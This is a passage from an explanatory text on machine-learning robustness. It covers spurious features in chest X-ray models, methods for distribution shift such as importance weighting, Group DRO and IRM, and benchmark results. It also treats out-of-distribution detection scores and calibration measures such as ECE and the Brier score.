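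Such changes can alter a prediction even when they are too small to see, because their effects add up across pixels. For example, a simple model might calculate the log-odds of pneumonia by multiplying each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. If an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by one step and darkens the rest by the same amount, the total rises by 50,176 × 0.01/255, or about 1.97. That is enough to raise the predicted probability from 20% to 64%. Random one-step changes mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is 224 times smaller.

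A common defence against adversarial attacks is to train the model on perturbed images, but a model that resists these attacks may still fail on images from a new scanner. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which robustness to adversarial changes did not carry over to natural distribution shift.

### Spurious features in real X-rays

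Zech and colleagues studied a real counterpart to the invented hospital marker, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the three hospital systems. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and measured each model's AUROC on patients it had not seen.

| Trained on | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
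| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint model scored 0.931 on the pooled data, but on either hospital's patients alone it did about as well as the model trained only there. AUROC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and in the pooled data most of the ill patients came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from the NIH. A model can therefore rank most of those pairs correctly by identifying the hospital, without detecting pneumonia. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

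To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on pooled patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled patients but 0.641 in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, and it is hard to say whether the joint model's lead there, shown in the table, was real.

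A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. The study did not show that the pneumonia model itself relied on this token, although later accounts often say it did, including *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026). The study found that most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so it would still have been identifiable with the token erased.

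A model might use the hospital as a clue because the lungs are hard to read, but models also use spurious features when a better feature would be enough by itself. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proved that this can happen even in very simple tasks where the better feature predicts the label perfectly. Li and colleagues describe one mechanism. Once the spurious feature lets the model fit most of the training examples, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so they barely change the model any further. The model can then memorise the few examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

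### When a feature counts as spurious

Whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model has to work. Nagarajan and colleagues make this explicit by starting from a set $\mathbb{D}$ of distributions. The best classifier is the one whose highest error on any of them is as low as possible:

$$h^* = \arg\min_h \max_{D \in \mathbb{D}} L_D(h)$$

The features that h* uses are "invariant", and all others are spurious. Adding a hospital to $\mathbb{D}$ can move a feature from one group to the other.

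At Hospital A, the marker and the lung reading are each right 90% of the time, for both ill and healthy patients. If their mistakes are independent, a rule that flags a patient only when both are positive flags 81% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, which raises accuracy to 97%. The marker is therefore a useful feature if the model will only ever run at Hospital A and the hospital keeps its machines and procedures. At Hospital C, which has no portable machines, the same rule never flags anyone.

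A feature can also predict well at every hospital and still be unwanted. A model that used signs of a portable X-ray machine might do well wherever those machines are kept for the sickest patients, but the doctors would already know which patients those were. Zech and colleagues mention a worse case, in which a model for collapsed lungs detects the chest tubes used to treat them. It could miss patients who have not been treated yet.

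Bell and Wang surveyed how machine learning papers use the word "spurious" and found four grounds for calling a feature spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, is not what a person would use, or does social harm. Very few of the papers used the definition from statistics, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. That definition would not help much here, because a correlation that is not causal can still be useful for prediction. The brightness of the night sky does not cause the tides, but both depend on the moon, so one could reasonably use the brightness to predict the tides.

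### Methods for training robust models

Importance weighting is the most direct response to covariate shift. The developer estimates how much more common each kind of input is in the new setting than in the training data, $w(x) = P_{\text{new}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, multiplies each training example's loss by that ratio, and trains as usual. This works because

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell]$$

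Suppose 20% of the training patients are over 65, but 60% of the patients at the new hospital will be. Each older patient in the training data gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the average loss is 0.6 for older patients and 0.2 for younger ones, the ordinary average is 0.28, while the weighted average is 0.44, which is the expected loss at the new hospital. To compute the weights, the developer needs some unlabelled data from the new hospital, or at least its age statistics. The method also requires that $P(Y\mid X)$ stay the same and that the training data include every kind of patient the new hospital has, because weighting can't make up for a group with no examples. For label shift, the weights are ratios of $P(Y)$ instead.

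Developers can use worst-group training without knowing the new mix of patients. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced a version called Group DRO, in which the developer divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. During training, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest losses. At Hospital A, the groups could be ill and healthy patients with and without the marker. A model that uses only the marker is right about all 90 ill patients who have it and all 810 healthy patients who lack it, so its average accuracy is 90%. But it is wrong about all 100 patients in the other two groups, so worst-group training penalises it heavily. The average loss of any mixture of groups is at most the loss of the worst one, so a model that performs well on the worst group will still perform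 well on average if the groups' shares change. However, someone has to choose and label the right groups, and the guarantee does not cover new groups.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to discover the reliable features by comparing several training environments, such as hospitals. It comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The model has two parts, a representation Φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier w that turns them into a prediction. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out the idea, w must be the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment e at once:

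$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose a developer trains on Hospital A and Hospital B, which uses portable machines for everyone. At A, half of the patients with the marker are ill, so the best prediction from the marker is 50%. At B it is 10%. No single classifier that uses the marker alone is best at both, so Φ has to leave the marker out. A positive lung reading means a 50% chance of illness at both hospitals, so the lungs can stay.

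This problem is usually infeasible to solve exactly, so developers add a penalty to the training loss that approximates the constraint. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the original guarantee covers linear models, and only if the training environments are diverse enough. If both training hospitals used the marker in the same way, IRM would keep it. IRM can also reject a good feature. If only 1% of Hospital B's patients were ill, a positive lung reading would mean about an 8% chance of illness there and 50% at Hospital A, so the reading would fail the same test as the marker.

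The last approach is broad pretraining, in which the developer trains a model on a very large and varied collection of data and then fine-tunes it for the task. The developer hopes the new setting will resemble something in the collection. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only this approach, which works by making everything in-distribution, had made significant progress. Pretraining helps less when the shift involves something rare or private, such as one hospital's staining procedure for tissue samples.

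All of these methods need an assumption about how the data will change. Any classifier is always wrong on some distribution, such as one with the same inputs but with every label different from the classifier's answer. Training data from another distribution cannot rule this one out. A developer therefore has to assume that something stays fixed, whether $P(Y\mid X)$, the distribution within each group, or the relation between certain features and the label. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes these assumptions, and the one behind ordinary training, as untestable. But a hospital can partly test them later by labelling some of its own X-rays.

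### What the benchmarks show

Even a careful attempt to repeat the original conditions can produce a shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had workers check the labels using the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

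The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their models to the old test images for years, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had benefited most from the tuning. The formula new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points described the results well. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest new images.

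In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern across many other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. On axes transformed to stretch the ends of the scale, the points fell close to a straight line. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a line fitted to 219 models had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

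This is good evidence that improving ordinary accuracy usually improves accuracy on shifted data as well. The two accuracies are not necessarily equal, and a developer needs results from several models in the new setting to know where the line is. The pattern also has exceptions. In Camelyon17, which is similar to the pneumonia example, models must find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The pattern also failed to hold for some kinds of artificial noise, and wrong labels in the training data can even reverse it, as discussed under conflicts between the properties. Pretrained models followed the line on only some datasets.

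Camelyon17 is also one of the ten datasets in WILDS, on which Koh and colleagues compared plain training with three methods for handling shift: IRM, Group DRO and CORAL. CORAL makes the average and spread of the model's internal features similar across training groups. The table gives accuracies in percent for four of the datasets.

| Dataset and test | Plain training, familiar data | Plain training, shifted data | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
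|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1: cell images from new experiments | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Amazon: reviewers near the bottom (10th percentile) | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments: worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

For Amazon and CivilComments, the "familiar" figure is the average over everyone. CivilComments was the only dataset on which the methods clearly helped. Its task is to detect toxic comments, and its training data include every group. On Camelyon17, repeated runs of the same method differed by several points, so its ranking of methods is unreliable. The drops may also not be typical of all shifts, because Koh and colleagues deliberately left out datasets on which they found no large drop.

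Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, ran the best-known comparison of methods for entirely new domains. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. They trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They gave every method the same network design and 20 randomly chosen settings for each test, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. Average accuracy was 67.0% for plain training, 67.2% for CORAL, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for Group DRO. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, however they chose among the settings.

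The results on one dataset are a little more favourable to IRM. This dataset shows handwritten digits in colours that predict the label differently in each domain, the kind of problem IRM was designed for. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and plain training 58.5%. When they used only the training domains, both scored about 52%. IRM could therefore find the right feature, but the developer needed information about the new domain to know when it had.

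### Doubts about the benchmarks

A developer who knows that spurious features are a problem may still not know which method to use. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that the rankings differed between benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds, which places land and water birds on mismatched backgrounds, was second worst on NICO++.

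Researchers have proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark. A normally trained model should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly. Difficulty here means how much the spurious feature in particular hurts performance. The researchers measure it by training one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then comparing how well the two predict the worst group's labels. ImageNetBG, which tests the effect of image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. MultiNLI, a language benchmark designed for another purpose, failed the third.

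Bell and colleagues advise developers to measure this difficulty on their own data and use the method that performed best on the most similar benchmark. This gave the best result on five of eight datasets, but the gains were often small. For CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the most similar benchmark was a set of pictures of birds in cities. The method chosen this way scored 74.0% on the worst group, compared with 74.2% for the method with the best average across valid benchmarks. Several simple methods, including reweighting or resampling the groups and Group DRO, did well almost everywhere. This fits the CivilComments result. However, these methods all rely on group labels, and the study does not show that they would help at a new hospital.

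### Recent models

Broad pretraining has not stopped models from using spurious features. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They collected 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a spurious feature, such as answering that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella in the sun. To confirm the cause, they generated images with and without the feature and kept a case only if the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. This left 124 patterns, each with one real image and ten generated ones.

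On the real images, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose the questions from GPT-4o's mistakes. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used to choose them, scored only 27.4%, compared with 78.8% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its score from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning a small model on some of the patterns raised its accuracy on unseen patterns from 35% to 78% but lowered its overall performance. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are considerably better. The newer models in Humanity's First Exam still made most of their errors on visual questions, but that study did not test whether spurious features were the cause.

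Li and colleagues used a generative classifier, which learns $P(X\mid Y)$, or what the images in each class look like. It has to model the whole image, whereas an ordinary classifier learns $P(Y\mid X)$ and can rely on whichever feature predicts the label. Their system adds random noise to a picture, uses an image-generating network to predict the noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for plain training. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital was 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for plain training.

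These are large gains for a method that needs no group labels, but the comparison included only models trained from scratch. Several methods in Bell and colleagues' study scored above 84% on the worst group in Waterbirds, with group labels and a different training setup. The generative classifier also lost average accuracy on two of the five datasets. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, while accuracy on the worst group rose from 53.3% to 61.4%. The classifier is also slower to use because it has to run the network several times for every possible label.

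Some of the most recent evidence comes from robotics. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot-control models on eight tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, under 42 kinds of change. Under normal conditions, the models succeeded 63.8% to 98.5% of the time. When the researchers changed the scene, the camera or the robot before the start, average success fell by 25 to 42 percentage points. Changes made during the task lowered it by 17 to 33 points. Some models still made the same grasping movement after the researchers had removed the object.

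Success under normal conditions did not reliably predict which robot model would cope best with change. In normal conditions, FastWAM succeeded 97.8% of the time and π0.5 93.3%. When conditions were changed before the start, FastWAM fell to 55.9% and π0.5 to 66.7%. A buyer who had looked only at the normal scores would have chosen the model that did worse after the changes, although eight tasks are too few for a precise ranking.

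## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A model that fails on unfamiliar inputs does less harm if those inputs are flagged before anyone acts on its answers. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input came from the training distribution or a different one.

Recognising unfamiliar inputs differs from performing well on shifted data, where the goal is to answer correctly rather than to flag the input. It also differs from predicting the model's errors, since a pneumonia model can misclassify an X-ray similar to its training data and correctly classify one from another hospital.

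Researchers disagree about how out-of-distribution (OOD) detection relates to outlier detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an outlier may be a rare case from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) starts from a standard definition of an outlier as a case so unusual that it seems "generated by a different mechanism", and concludes that OOD detection is one use of outlier detection.

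### A knee, a child and a new scanner

Most of the research concerns semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes that were not in the training data. A model trained only on cats and dogs, for example, has no correct label for an airplane. Under covariate shift, a familiar class looks different but keeps its label. New classes can be near to the training classes or far from them. For a model trained on some dog breeds, an unseen breed is near and an airplane is far. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats visually similar medical conditions as an even finer-grained problem.

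If the pneumonia model, trained on adults, receives a knee X-ray, it should give no answer, because neither "pneumonia" nor "healthy" makes sense. A child's chest X-ray does have a correct answer, but nobody has shown that the model can find it, so a radiologist should read the image until the hospital has tested the model on children. When the hospital installs a new scanner, it mainly wants the model to keep working. A burst of alarms in the first week would be a good reason to test the model, but an alarm on every image would make the model useless.

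All three images are unlike the training data, but a detector that catches one may miss another. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, sorted shifts into five types and found that recent detectors detected new classes very well but were inconsistent on the other types.

### Three common scores

Most detectors compute a score from a model that someone has already trained. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the model's confidence in its own answer. If $z_c$ is the logit for class c, the raw number that the network computes before converting it to a probability, then

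$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The energy score uses the same logits but keeps their overall size:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Suppose one X-ray gets logits of 6 for pneumonia and 4 for healthy, and another gets 1 and −1. The MSP is 0.88 for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy scores are 6.13 and 1.13, so the second image looks less like the training data.

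Mahalanobis distance uses the model's features, the list of numbers $e(x)$ in the layer just before the logits. The developer computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

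The matrix makes the distance relative to the usual spread. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a difference of 10 units in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while a difference of 5 units in the second adds 25.

### From a score to a decision

All three scores are meant to be higher for familiar inputs than for foreign ones. The detector accepts an input if its score S(x) is at least a threshold λ and flags it otherwise. Nobody knows which foreign inputs will arrive, so benchmarks often set λ from familiar data alone, at the value that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The share of foreign inputs accepted at that threshold is called FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where "positive" means familiar.

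Suppose a set of 1,000 chest X-rays includes ten knee X-rays by mistake, and the detector's FPR@95 is 20%. The detector flags eight of the knees and about 50 of the 990 chests, so only about one in seven flagged images is a knee.

AUROC here is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random foreign one. It needs no threshold, which suits researchers, but a working system has to make a yes-or-no decision, as Diers and Pigorsch stress. The two measures can also disagree, as they do in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 21 detectors on EVA-02, an accurate ImageNet classifier, and reported the best result for each set of foreign images.

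| Foreign images | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO, new classes checked by hand | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The last two sets have nearly the same AUROC, but the share of images that pass the threshold is 17 percentage points higher for Fi-ImageNet-1k. Its 655 photographs come from ImageNet's own validation set, where they were mislabelled. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Annotators kept only images they could assign to a specific class outside ImageNet's 1,000. People had already confused these images with ImageNet classes, so the images are harder to recognise as unfamiliar than most images from outside those classes that a system would meet.

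### The argument that the scores answer other questions

Li and colleagues argue that no refinement of these scores will fix OOD detection. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the model's features are, and MSP measures the model's confidence in its choice among the known classes. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

A model can tell cats from planes and trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs. A small network trained on those three classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, reached 95% accuracy. But its features for dogs, which were not in its training data, overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

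They next measured how well the features of four ImageNet models could separate familiar images from foreign ones. For each set of foreign images, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both kinds of image. A real detector never gets the foreign examples. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two on the harder sets. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate them better using the same features.

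Even when features contain the information needed to tell foreign images from familiar ones, it can be hard to use. In another experiment, the researchers used both kinds of image to find the principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever worked best, and computed Mahalanobis distance from those alone. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that helped most with one foreign set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind of foreign images to expect in order to choose them.

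A detector may also work better when an unfamiliar feature resembles the image region the model relies on. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.837 for ink marks that resembled that region and 0.621 for marks that did not. A detector could therefore miss a marker on an X-ray because of the marker's colour.

Low confidence doesn't always mean that an input is unlike the training data. A model should be unsure about an early pneumonia that radiologists would argue over, even though the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs are also ambiguous, because they show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, scores based on the logits had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on cars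 and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 models and three foreign sets, MSP accepted 66.5% of foreign images at the 95% threshold.

One proposed remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on a sample of foreign images. It improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of familiar classes that looked different from the training images. A hospital that used it might detect more knee images but misread more images from the new scanner. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its training examples resembled the foreign inputs the model later received. Epistemic uncertainty, covered in the next section, shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though foreign inputs remain possible.

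### Why density models do not settle the matter

A generative model of the training images might seem a more direct solution. It can estimate the density p(x), roughly how common images like x are in the training distribution, and a detector can flag images with low values. But if π is the share of inputs that are foreign, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{foreign}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{foreign}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

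and the model supplies only p(x). An image can be rare among familiar inputs and even rarer among foreign ones.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse model of the familiar data is better at detecting foreign inputs. Each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect density model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the familiar mean at an enormous negative number flags the highest values and has an AUROC of 0.92.

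Real images can produce much larger failures. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The model's likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.091 against photographs of house numbers, so in about 91% of pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one house number, it ranked the house number as more familiar.

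This is partly because the point of highest density may look nothing like a typical sample. In a standard normal distribution with 10,000 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 100 units away from it. A detector can check an input's distance from the centre instead of its density, which is one version of a typicality test. However, the point whose coordinates are all 1 passes this test because it is exactly 100 units from the centre, even though it is clearly unusual. The coordinates of a real sample average close to 0. The detector's designer still has to choose which properties to check, and the best choice depends on the kind of unfamiliar inputs it needs to detect.

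### Larger pretrained models

Defenders of OOD detection can point to rapid gains on benchmarks. Barkley and colleagues used features from DINOv3, a family of vision models pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and measured each input's Mahalanobis distance from a single average of all the familiar data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the similar classes of CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, AUROC rose from 0.864 for the smallest model to 0.970 for the largest. On harder tests with ImageNet classes, the largest model reached 0.865 on SSB-hard and 0.908 on NINCO.

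This is a good reply to the dog experiment, whose features came from a network trained on only three classes, but a weaker one to the rest of the critique. Li and colleagues had also tested DINOv2, a large model from the previous generation, and even with it the oracle's error on new ImageNet classes was over 5%. As with accuracy on shifted data, pretraining may help partly because the pretraining data already included the supposedly new classes, so the benchmark is a poor guide to performance on inputs missing from that data. In tests on *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images, detectors built on the image-and-text model CLIP failed even on a task with almonds that the researchers had chosen because it was simple.

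A more accurate model is not always better at detecting inputs unlike its training data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly.

With models like CLIP, a detector can also compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and a list of other things the image might show. It flags the image if the familiar names account for too little of the total similarity. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) improved the choice of other names and lowered average FPR@95 on four common benchmarks from 30.6% to 26.9%.

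Rozumnyi and colleagues found that results on Fi-ImageNet-1k depended heavily on the list of names. Their best model accepted 68.9% of the foreign images when the names came from a general dictionary, 51.3% when a language model suggested close relatives of each familiar class, and 6.0% when the list contained the actual names of the foreign classes. Every detector they tested without those actual names accepted at least 51%. The model's features could therefore separate these images quite well, but the detector needed information about the foreign classes, much as in the experiment with selected components.

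Some detectors score poorly because the benchmark is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. Memos, the class it was meant to flag as unfamiliar, had been in its training data. After retraining without memos, the same detector scored 0.911. A classifier that was given the labels still did better, at 0.985, and similar gaps appeared in other tests where the unfamiliar class had not leaked into the training data.

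### Flagging likely errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detectors should aim to catch a model's wrong answers, whatever their cause. The line between inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that don't is often arbitrary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. A detector that rejected every photograph after the first step would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

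They also simulated a perfect OOD detector. In most tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. A perfect detector can miss a much larger share when foreign inputs are rare. Among the 1,000 X-rays, ten of which show knees, the pneumonia model misreads about 99 of the 990 chests. If any answer about a knee counts as an error, a perfect OOD detector catches 10 of about 109 errors.

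*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection at best a rough proxy for finding errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites studies in which methods designed for OOD detection generally did worse at finding a model's failures.

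Krumpl and colleagues measured both abilities. The table gives AUROC for three detectors, including GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network.

| Detector | Right v. wrong answers, familiar images | Foreign v. familiar images the model gets right | Foreign v. familiar images it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
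| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

MSP is good at finding errors on familiar images but often confuses those misclassified images with foreign ones. GRAM separates foreign images from familiar ones equally well whether the familiar ones are classified correctly or not, but it is no better than chance at finding errors on familiar images. A hospital that wants to catch both misclassified chest images and knee images submitted by mistake may need two detectors.

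Guérin and colleagues are right that a model's errors matter more to a hospital than the origin of an image. But unexpected inputs remain a problem even when a detector is designed to catch errors. Measuring how well it catches errors on children's X-rays requires labelled X-rays of children, and nobody has labelled examples of a kind of input that nobody has thought of.

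## Calibrated uncertainty

The easiest score to get for catching errors is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia, 60%" will probably look harder at the X-ray than one who reads "pneumonia, 95%". This helps only if the probabilities are accurate.

### Defining and measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so that 80 out of every 100 answers with 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

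$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat Y$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true label and $\hat P$ the confidence.

This definition pools all the labels. Suppose the hospital's pneumonia model states 90% confidence in every answer and classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, but only half of its pneumonia diagnoses are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated by this definition, even though its confidence in those diagnoses should have been 50%. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also give a stricter definition, under which the probability of each label has to be right. Of the patients given a 30% chance of pneumonia, 30% must have it. Like most researchers, they measure the weaker version because it is more practical.

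Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into M bins by confidence and compare the averages in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Take a model that makes 1,000 predictions. It is 95% confident in 600 of them and gets 90% of those right. It is 70% confident in the other 400 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The model is overconfident, by seven percentage points on average.

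The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose one bin holds 100 answers at 61% confidence, of which 71 are correct, and 100 answers at 69%, of which 59 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence is off by ten percentage points in each group. Narrower bins avoid this problem but hold fewer answers, so chance alone can create gaps between confidence and accuracy. With ten answers in a bin at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about ten percentage points.

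A low ECE does not make a model useful either. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by returning the base rate every time. If 10% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance is calibrated even under the strict definition, but it cannot help doctors decide whom to treat because it does not distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

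### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Two older measures, the Brier score and log loss, reflect both calibration and discrimination, and lower values are better for both. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

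Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true chance of illness is q and the model reports p, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

If an event has probability q and a model predicts p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The model cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. When q is 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1. The absolute error |p − y|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, rewards exaggeration, because its expected value is 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a prediction of 1.

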